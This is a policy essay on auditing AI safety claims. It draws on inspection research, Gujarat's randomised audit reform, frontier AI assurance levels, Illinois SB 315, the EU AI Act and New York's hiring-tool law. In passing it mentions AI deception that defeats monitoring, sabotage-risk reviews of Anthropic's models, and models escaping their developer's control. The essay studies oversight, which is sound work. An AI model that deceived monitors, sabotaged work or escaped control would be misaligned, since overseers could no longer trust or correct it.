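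Inspectors' findings are another source of evidence. In the review by Schubert and colleagues, inspected workplaces were about 32% less likely to break safety rules, though the confidence interval just included no effect. These findings measure compliance, and how much compliance reduces harm depends on the rules. They also vary with inspectors' training and with which violations inspectors notice and report. Firms may also improve only where they are inspected. The review describes a US study in which companies caught breaking the rules in one state later committed fewer violations there and more in other states.

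Accident inquiries are the only source that examines real disasters in detail, and they can trace one back to something as small as a missing padlock or an unread report. But they begin only after a failure. The Buncefield investigators could establish that a switch was disabled, but they could not tell from that how many depots had the same fault and never caught fire. Nobody holds an inquiry into an explosion that an inspector prevented, so inquiries record almost none of a regulator's successes.

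The case for inspecting against disasters is therefore an inference. Inspectors get workplaces to fix faults, and unfixed faults have caused disasters, so it is common sense that inspection prevents some disasters, but we can't estimate from this how many.

### What carries over to AI

The injury studies are most relevant to faults an inspector can see, such as a missing machine guard. Much of the equipment and routine around an AI model is also visible. An inspector can check whether the automatic shutdown has its own sensor, whether operators can overrule the model's advice, and whether anyone reads the logs. But an inspector can't see whether the model itself will fail on unfamiliar data.

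An inspector has to test the model itself to find faults in it, and testing for rare failures is slow. A system that gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 cases still has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. The tests also have to resemble the cases the system will meet in use, which is hard when some of those cases are ones the testers did not expect.

There is little evidence on inspection for hazards that are hard to see. *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave* (Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few randomised trials. It assigned 96 Norwegian municipalities to inspections of their home-care services, workshops with inspectors or a control group. Schubert and colleagues report that, with inspections, sick leave tended to fall for muscle and joint problems and rise for psychological problems, but neither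 change was statistically significant. The follow-up was short, and strained backs and stress are very different from software faults. Still, the result gives reason not to assume that the 9% figure from American factories applies to dangers an inspector cannot see.

AI also differs from machinery in that hundreds of sites may run the same model, whereas a guard protects only one machine. If an inspector finds a fault at one hospital and the developer corrects it for every customer, the inspection does far more good than a factory visit could. A trial might miss this benefit because the control hospitals would improve too. The developer's next update could also introduce a new fault at every site soon after an inspection.

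A new AI regulator would not have the years of injury records that OSHA used to choose its targets, but it could still choose some inspections by lottery. Unlike Cal/OSHA, it could also make sure researchers can get the full list it draws from. Such a study need not be expensive. The federal one had a budget of about $153,000 because it used data that OSHA and others already collected, according to AISP's *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, has shown that the method also works for private inspectors. For AI, the outcome measured would have to be common, such as faults still present a year later, and someone other than the original inspector should measure it.

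## Can private auditors do the checking?

State inspectors can visit only a small share of workplaces each year. A government could get more of them checked by making companies hire private auditors and submit the results, and Illinois has now chosen this approach for AI. But outside checkers did not prevent the Buncefield explosion or the loss of the Nimrod. An experiment in India tested what makes private auditors report truthfully.

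### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, one of India's most industrial states, has required private pollution audits since 1996, when its High Court introduced them because state inspections seemed to be failing. A plant with a high potential to pollute had to hire an audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a yearly report to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

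On paper, the system had good safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify each team every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

However, the plant still chose and paid its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the results were unreliable. The low prices supported this view. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some people in the trade said a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, a price at which the auditor had probably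 not taken all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the rules for some plants and not others. Their sample was all 473 plants that needed these audits in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules, which ran through 2009 and 2010, made four changes:

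1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover a full set of measurements and a small profit.
3. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which visits the colleges would check.
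4. In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The most accurate third received 52,500 rupees per audit, the middle third 40,000 and the least accurate third 35,000.

To find out how honest audits were under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges on unannounced visits to some of the plants still using it. At those plants, 29% of audit reports falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Reports on particulates, the fine solids in chimney smoke, were even less accurate. According to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the poverty research centre J-PAL, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when 59% did. They reported nearly three-quarters of plants as just below the limit, when only 19% were.

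Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully on the plants assigned to them than on the plants that had hired them. The old system's main fault was therefore its incentives, and better-qualified auditors would probably have done little to fix it.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, and most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a longer account of the same project, reports that one common measure of organic waste in water was around 150 milligrams per litre under the new rules, instead of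 300.

### Why it worked, and where it might not

An honest report only matters if somebody acts on it. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and almost 10% of the plants had lost their utilities for some period in the year before the experiment. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the pollution limit, which would explain why the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution the most.

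The researchers made the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, but not from a randomised comparison. A government that copied only the cheapest change couldn't count on the same result. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors and double-checking in January 2015, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development projects and supported this one.

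The new system cost about $580 more per plant per year, $400 for proper audits and $180 for the back-checks. Duflo and colleagues valued the reduction in pollution at about $7,275 per plant, using pollution charges in China and Colombia. They regard both the cost and benefit estimates as tentative, and could not rule out that the reform brought no net benefit.

The project also tested more frequent state inspection. Retired regulator staff made extra visits to a random half of a larger group of plants, raising inspections there from about 1.4 to 3.1 per plant each year. The regulator then cited those plants more than twice as often but imposed hardly any more of its costly penalties. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which chance could explain. This analysis was preliminary, and its margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.26 to a rise of about 0.06. Extra inspections may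 therefore have worked as well as the better audits did, so the experiment doesn't show that private auditors work better than state inspectors.

J-PAL thinks it reasonable to assume that similar reforms would work in other audit markets, but Duflo and colleagues wrote that their findings may not apply to other sectors. For AI, I expect the answer to depend on which of the four checks the auditor is making.

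A pollution reading has a right answer, and a second person with the same instrument can get it a few days later. Much of the third and fourth checks can be repeated in the same way. A second auditor can look for the fire suppression system, trace the sensor cable or rerun a test on the same version of a model. The second check, whether the reasoning is sound, is harder to repeat. Two competent engineers could honestly disagree about whether an AI system will give dangerous advice once in 100 years or once in 20, and a regulator could not fairly cut one's pay for disagreeing with the other. But a second reader would still catch the most obvious failures, such as a hazard log with 40% of its entries still open.

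### When the state does the work itself

After Gujarat's reform, the auditors were still private firms, but the companies they audited no longer chose them. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) treats such "publicly-appointed" auditors as a separate type, alongside public bodies, auditors selected by the company and the company's own staff. The paper examines nine existing regimes to determine which type should audit advanced AI.

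Eight of the nine regimes are American and cover civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the European Union's regime for large online platforms. For each, Stein and colleagues recorded who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. They also rated how badly the industry could harm outsiders, how uncertain the risks are, how much it costs to verify a company's claims and how sensitive the information is. They call the combination of these four "criticality".

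Public bodies generally did more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few firms dominated the market. In aviation, they are heavily involved at every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the state only supervises the auditors.

Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into three steps for choosing an auditor. A government first asks how critical the audit is. If it is highly critical, independence matters most, and a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work. The government then asks who has, or could acquire, the necessary staff, skills and access, and how many audits there will be. A large number of routine audits favours private firms. Finally, the government picks the type of auditor that fits both answers.

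Take the invented chemical plant with the shared sensor. An explosion could kill people outside the plant, little is known about how often such AI systems fail, and the auditor has to go on site and trace cables. The first step therefore points to a public body or its appointee. If thousands of plants installed similar systems, a public body might not be able to visit them all, and private auditors appointed by the state would be a sensible compromise. (Stein and colleagues looked only at the companies that build AI models, so this application goes beyond their paper.)

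The weakness of Stein and colleagues' method is that it shows what governments do but does not measure whether their approach works. Aviation has some of the heaviest public involvement of the nine regimes, yet *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Some of the ratings are also crude. The measure of uncertainty, for example, is based on the length of an industry's ISO standards and the share still in development.

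For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that concern critical risks and need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms, under public supervision, could audit a developer's management and security and run standard tests of its models. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for this. They scaled the number of auditing staff in other regimes to the size of the AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. Scaling from the medical device regime gives 100 to 200 people, and scaling from nuclear cybersecurity, which has only about 40 staff, gives 1,250 to 2,000.

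### Auditing the companies that build the models

Brundage and colleagues propose a larger role for private auditors of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Auditors would use confidential information to check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards.

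Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate report on one model can still mislead. A developer might have excellent controls on its public chatbot while its own staff use a stronger model with fewer safeguards. It might also change a filter or connect a new tool the week after the audit, so that the audit no longer describes the product customers use, even though the model is the same.

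Audits differ greatly in how much they can establish, so Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, the auditor has "black-box" access and can send the model inputs and read its outputs. "White-box" access includes the model's internal workings, and "grey-box" access falls in between. The costs below are Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can still miss | Cost |
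|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model (black-box) and a little internal information | Anything the company deliberately hides | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Important systems (grey-box), safety documents, samples of training and test records, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
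| 3. High | Several years | All models (white-box) and any system, process or decision | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware and sites at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. An auditor working this way on the Nimrod safety case would have accepted the claim that the bay had a fire suppression system. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, checks whether staff followed the rules for releasing a model, and confirms that the model under audit is the one in use. This covers much of the third check and some of the second. The fourth check needs continuous monitoring, which begins on a limited scale at level 2 and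 is extensive at level 3.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-year, given enough investment. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 but were much less sure.

An audit at any of these levels would miss the shared sensor at the chemical plant. The proposal leaves out companies that only use other developers' models, and Brundage and colleagues say that high-risk uses also need their own assessments. A thorough audit of the developer would still help the plant's engineers, who cannot examine the model's training themselves, but it would not cover the plant's wiring.

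### The argument over government auditors

Brundage and colleagues give two main reasons not to rely on government alone. First, frontier AI changes quickly, and most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. Second, governments will already write the rules, enforce them and use AI for national security, so leaving the audits to private firms would keep governments from gaining too much power.

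Their own figures weaken the first argument, at least for Britain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. METR, a well-known private non-profit that evaluates AI models, has between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, another evaluator, has 15 to 20. The American government's equivalent is much smaller, which suggests that the shortage depends partly on how much governments choose to spend. The argument about power doesn't depend on staff numbers and is harder to answer.

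Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, and would presumably gain business if audits became standard. But the paper says a purely private system would be inadequate, and recommends that governments set minimum standards, supervise auditors and punish negligent ones. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere.

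The main disagreement is over who should run the most sensitive tests, such as tests of whether a model without its safeguards could help someone make a biological weapon. Stein and colleagues would leave these to a public body or its appointees because a leak could be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues think private auditors can run them under strict confidentiality, for instance by working on the developer's premises, and expect government involvement to be needed mainly at level 4. Neither paper has evidence on how often either kind of auditor leaks.

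Payment is a problem for any private system. Brundage and colleagues say that pay must not depend on the findings, but recognise that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still soften a report in the hope of being hired again. They want someone other than the developer to pay for level 3 audits. For the lower levels, they call for urgent research on alternatives, such as payment by insurers or from a fund run by a regulator.

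The small number of developers makes this worse. In other fields, a common rule is that no client should supply more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Suppose there are six frontier developers, the number Stein and colleagues assumed when they estimated how concentrated the market is. An auditor that worked only for those six would get at least a sixth of its fees, about 17%, from one of them, so it could meet the rule only by finding other clients.

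### What American states require

Illinois is the first American state to make frontier developers hire auditors. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026. The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

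The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the work. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that neither side may have a financial interest in the other and payment cannot depend on the results. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises or take no notes.

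The Act's text on the Illinois General Assembly website requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, in which the developer defines its own risk thresholds. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. An audit should reveal a company that ignores its own framework, but a company that sets lenient thresholds and keeps to them might well pass, because the auditor mainly judges compliance rather than whether the thresholds are wise.

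The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, but Brundage and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no generally accepted audit criteria yet. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), Cooley expects audits to involve difficult judgements about model safety and whether mitigations work. The first few auditors will therefore have a lot of freedom to decide how thoroughly to check, and developers will choose which auditor to use.

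The Act also covers only some kinds of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If a model gave a chemical plant bad advice by mistake and the plant exploded, the accident would probably not count, even if more than 50 people died.

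Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. According to Latham & Watkins and to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. Cooley says only that they receive "the audit report". If the state's copy is redacted, Illinois officials will know less about the audit than the company they regulate. The developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and five years afterwards.

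A developer that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The $1 million maximum is about the price of a level 2 audit, and at most 0.2% of the revenue of any developer large enough to need one. Bad publicity may be a stronger incentive to comply.

California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) impose many of the same duties, but neither requires an audit. They do require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and mitigations. The table compares these laws with the two systems in Gujarat.

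| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor checks | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant, at a negotiated price | Pollution and how the plant controls it | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | A central pool, at a fixed rate | The same, with 20% of readings repeated | The plant and the regulator |
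| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Compliance with the Act, and internal controls | The developer in full; the public, and apparently the state, with redactions |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No audit required | No audit required | No audit required | The public sees the developer's own account |

California's SB 813 is voluntary and lets the audited party pay, so it keeps the conflict of interest that the Gujarat reform removed. AB 1405, also from California, would have auditors enrol with the state. Of these bills, the ASSURE Act (AB 1), proposed in December 2026, comes closest to the Gujarat reform because the state would assign evaluators to work inside the developers.

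Federal law could change all of this. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard that its emergency management agency considers substantially equivalent. A draft federal bill that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had been circulating in Congress would override some state laws. After Politico published the draft in October 2026, Anthropic said it would rewrite that part, The Next Web reported.

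### What Illinois could borrow from Gujarat

Illinois has adopted the kind of safeguards Gujarat had before the experiment, including qualifications for auditors. Its ban on payment by results goes a little further. But Illinois has adopted none of the four changes the researchers tested. A developer that dislikes its auditor's report can hire a different auditor the next year, and nobody has to repeat any of the auditor's work.

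The state could fix much of this at modest cost. Suppose six developers each need a level 2 audit costing $1 million, and a second team repeats a fifth of the work. The total would be about $7.2 million a year. Six developers that just met the revenue threshold would have a combined revenue of $3 billion, so a levy of 0.24% of revenue would cover the audits. Illinois already plans to charge large developers a fee to pay for running the Act, so it would not need a new way to collect the money.

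Finding the auditors would be harder. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers often lack experience of formal audits. Many AI experts also own shares in the companies that need auditing. More auditors applied for the Gujarat experiment than it could use, but with only three or four qualified firms, random assignment would do less to keep auditors independent of developers. It would still stop a developer from dismissing an auditor for an unwelcome report.

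Back-checks would also need to be adapted for AI. Gujarat's colleges usually rechecked a plant within days, before its emissions had changed much. An AI developer can replace a model in that time, so it would have to keep the audited version and its settings for the second team. The auditor would have to record each test in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

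### METR and Anthropic

Some developers already invite outside checks. Anthropic asked METR to review a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR looked at the company's methods, test results and descriptions of its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first level 1 audits. METR has also read the unredacted version of a safety document and told the public whether the redactions were reasonable, which is useful when readers cannot see what was removed.

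In November 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said it understated how much the company's AI progress was speeding up. In a separate assessment that month, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

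METR's criticism is a good sign, because an evaluator that needs a developer's permission to see its next model has an incentive to be lenient. Gujarat's auditors had a similar incentive under the old rules, and many of them hid violations. But one frank review doesn't show that evaluators in general will be frank, particularly if developers can choose more agreeable ones.

The redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Anthropic's reason for them may be good, but it applies only to publication. A regulator, or a second evaluator bound to secrecy, could still be allowed to read the same evidence and check whether METR got it right.

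## What do current laws on high-risk uses have checked?

Illinois and California regulate the companies that train the most capable AI models. Laws on high-risk uses apply according to what an AI system does, so they can also cover a hospital or gas network operator that has never trained a model. The broadest is the AI Act, which the European Union passed in 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. A much narrower New York City law on hiring tools has been in force since 2023, and two outside investigations have examined how well it works.

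### An ambulance dispatcher under the AI Act

Suppose a company sells software that listens to emergency calls and decides which callers should get an ambulance first. A wrong ranking could kill someone, and the Act lists emergency dispatch among its high-risk uses.

As the provider, the company must run a risk management process under Article 9 for as long as the product is in use. It has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and choose measures against them. As in the ISO/IEC guide, safer design comes first and information for users last. If the software misunderstands callers with strong accents, the company might train it on more varied voices, have it pass unclear calls to a person, and warn dispatchers in the manual. The company must also test the software against thresholds set beforehand and judge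 whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The system then undergoes a conformity assessment under Article 43, which is meant to show that it meets the Act's requirements. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) describes the two routes. Under "internal control", the provider examines its own quality management and technical documents. Under the other route, a notified body examines them. Notified bodies are organisations, usually private certification companies, that a national authority has approved to assess products under EU law. They can demand further tests, run their own and refuse a certificate.

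The Act puts dispatch software on the internal route. The company reviews its own file, signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and enters the product in an EU database. No outsider has to read the risk assessment before the software is used. Suppose the company relies on dispatchers to catch the software's mistakes, but they see only the software's transcript. If the software mishears a caller, the dispatcher reads the same wrong words. This is the same flaw as the chemical plant's shared sensor, and only the company, which has already missed it, is required to look for it.

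The ambulance service is the deployer. Under Article 26, it must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained staff with the authority to intervene, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the service has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. These deployers include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The ambulance service would have to describe who could be harmed and how, how its staff will oversee the software, and what they will do if something goes wrong. It would have to send the result to the authority but would not have to wait for approval. Article 27 exempts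 the safety systems of gas, water and electricity networks from this assessment.

Once the software is in use, it can be investigated by a national market surveillance authority, a regulator that polices products already on sale. The authority can see the provider's documents and training data, and the source code if other ways of checking have fallen short. It can order the provider to fix the software or take it off the market, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The provider must collect data on how the software performs and report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 days if someone may have died as a result.

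But when the software ranks a call too low, the delay may look like the result of a slow ambulance. Neither the company nor the ambulance service will know it has an incident to report unless somebody compares the call recording with the ranking. The Act also sets no minimum number of inspections, so the authority might never visit.

The table sets these duties against the four checks.

| Check | What the Act requires for the dispatch software | Who does it | Must an outsider confirm it before use? |
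|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does an assessment exist? | Risk management records (Article 9) and a rights assessment (Article 27) | Provider and ambulance service | No, though the authority receives the rights assessment |
| 2. Is it sound? | Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Provider | No |
| 3. Are its mitigations in place? | Comparing the design with the documents (Article 43) and arranging human oversight (Article 26) | Provider and ambulance service | No |
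| 4. Do they still work in use? | Monitoring, incident reports and market surveillance | Provider and ambulance service, and the authority if it investigates | Use has already begun |

The Act therefore makes somebody responsible for every check, which was not the case for the Nimrod. It also gives the authority the power to repeat any of them, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the two organisations will carry out a check.

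How much the checks reveal will also depend on what the checker does. Buscemi and colleagues divided the Act's demands into eleven requirements and listed ways to verify each one. They separated "controls", which examine procedures and safeguards, from tests of how the system behaves. All seven of their methods for human oversight are controls. One usefully confirms that an operator can take over the system at any time, but it does not measure how often a tired dispatcher notices the software is wrong.

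Five of the seven methods for technical robustness count as tests. Several of these only involve checking whether the provider has done something, such as exposing the system to extreme cases or trying to attack it, so an assessor could complete them without running the software. Buscemi and colleagues did not intend the list to be exhaustive, and a good assessor would go further.

### Which uses need an outside check

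Most high-risk uses take the same internal route as the dispatch software.

| Use | Who checks before deployment |
|---|---|
| AI in medical devices and other products that already need outside certification | A notified body, as part of the product's usual assessment |
| Biometrics, such as recognising faces at a distance or inferring emotions, where the Act allows it | A notified body, unless the provider fully applies official standards |
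| Safety systems for gas, water, heating, electricity, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure | The provider |
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits and emergency dispatch | The provider |
| Policing, migration and courts, apart from biometrics | The provider |

Whether software needs assessment by a notified body does not depend on how large an accident it could cause. Software that helps doctors read X-rays generally needs it because medical devices of that kind already did. Software that keeps the pressure in a city's gas mains within safe limits does not need it, though its failure could kill far more people at once.

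According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because existing certifiers had experience in product safety, and many of the listed uses pose a different kind of risk. That is a fair reason for hiring tools, which few certifiers would have known how to judge in 2024, but it is less convincing for gas networks, where the risk of an explosion is closer to product safety. Article 43 lets the European Commission extend outside assessment to the other listed uses after considering how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

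Biometrics is the only use on the list that now needs an outside check. A provider has to use a notified body while official standards are missing, but once the standards exist and the provider applies them in full, it can choose to check itself. The outside check could therefore become optional at the point when assessors have agreed standards to apply.

A provider that needs a notified body may choose which one. The Act requires these bodies to be independent of the companies they assess, but Gujarat's old rules required the same of pollution auditors, and the plants there also chose their own. Public bodies do the assessments in two cases. If police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the AI Office, which is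 part of the Commission, performs the pre-market assessment for systems built on general-purpose models.

Many dangerous uses fall outside these rules. The Act excludes AI that is only for military purposes and leaves aircraft largely to aviation law. Its list of critical infrastructure does not mention chemical plants. The hypothetical system that advises operators on reactor temperature would probably not count as high-risk unless it was a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment. An inspector acting under Europe's separate laws on major-accident sites could still ask about the sensor, but the AI Act would not require anyone to do so.

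A provider can also decide that a system on the list is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider doesn't need approval beforehand, but it must write down its reasons and show them to the authority on request.

### When the duties begin

For now, a European company can sell the dispatch software without doing any of this. The Act's duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until the later date, notified bodies examine AI medical devices under the medical device rules alone.

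The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 because much of what the system needed was late. Many governments had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their national authorities. Buscemi and colleagues wrote that countries were unevenly prepared, that governments were designating notified bodies only gradually and that the European standards were still unfinished. They also found no complete guide to turning the Act's requirements into practical checks, so they wrote one.

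Without standards, the provider of the dispatch software has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is "appropriate", and an authority that disagrees has no agreed figure to cite. The extra 16 months give standards bodies time to finish and regulators time to hire, though the previous deadline also gave them time to do so.

The Act as passed in 2024 exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An ambulance service that bought the software in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before these duties applied.

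### New York's law on hiring tools

Unlike the EU, New York City requires an outside check on automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job candidates, or employees for promotion, unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The law defines this audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses such a tool. These duties have applied since July 2023. A biased hiring tool can deprive people of their livelihoods, and the law shows what can happen to an audit duty when enforcement is weak.

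The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its highest selection rate for any group. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scored 0.3 would comply by publishing that figure, though the discrimination might still violate other laws.

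The law covers the first of the four checks by requiring an audit, and a small part of the second by requiring that the audit measure bias by race and sex. It does not require a wider risk assessment or any mitigation, so an auditor has no safeguards to look for under the third check or to retest under the fourth. Repeating the audit each year would at least show whether the ratios had changed.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

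About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

These findings don't prove mass disobedience, because the students could not show that any employer had broken the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use a tool the law covers. It might also have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, still be looking for an auditor, or never have heard of the law. Employers with no posted notice might have emailed it to candidates. The study calls this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

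The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, which nobody knows. If half did, about 9% of those employers had posted an audit. The rate would be 46% if one in ten did, and 92% if only one in twenty did.

Employers have a lot of influence over whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies could use the same software, and only one would need an audit. The other could say that its recruiters give the score slightly less weight than the interview, and a job applicant would have no way to check this.

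Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had good reason not to publish them, since publishing could help someone sue for discrimination. The penalty for a single violation that lasted all year was at most $547,500, and a discrimination case can cost much more, according to the study. So no one could tell from the published audits whether the law was reducing discrimination.

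The EU's rules have a similar weakness, because a provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk. But the provider must write down its reasons and give them to any authority that asks. A regulator could then settle the cases that the students had to leave open, if it knew which companies to ask.

New York's law also places its duties on the employer, who usually leases the tool from a software company. *Null Compliance* points out that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's system and training data. The EU's approach is better on this point because its main duties fall on the company that built the system.

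Another gap concerns the meaning of "independent". *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that Local Law 144 defines independence only by who the auditor is. An auditor with no financial tie to the employer could still test the hiring tool with an AI system that is built on the same underlying model and has the same blind spots. The paper proposes minimum standards for the technology and evidence an auditor uses, which it describes as a modest change to the law's wording.

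### The city finds one problem and the state finds 17

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report.

The city department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These potential cases concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law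 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

These 17 are only possible violations, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few close calls. Both teams reviewed the same companies, so the department had trouble judging what it read. The Comptroller found that, when deciding whether companies had broken the law, the department did not use its formal review workbook or consult the city's technology office, though both were available.

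The 32 companies were probably also more compliant than average. The department took their names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published audits, so all of them had done at least part of what the law requires. The review did not cover employers that needed an audit but never got one, the violators a regulator would most want to find.

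The department relied on complaints to find violations. To test this, the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. The helpline misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached the department. It told one caller to complain to the employer they were reporting.

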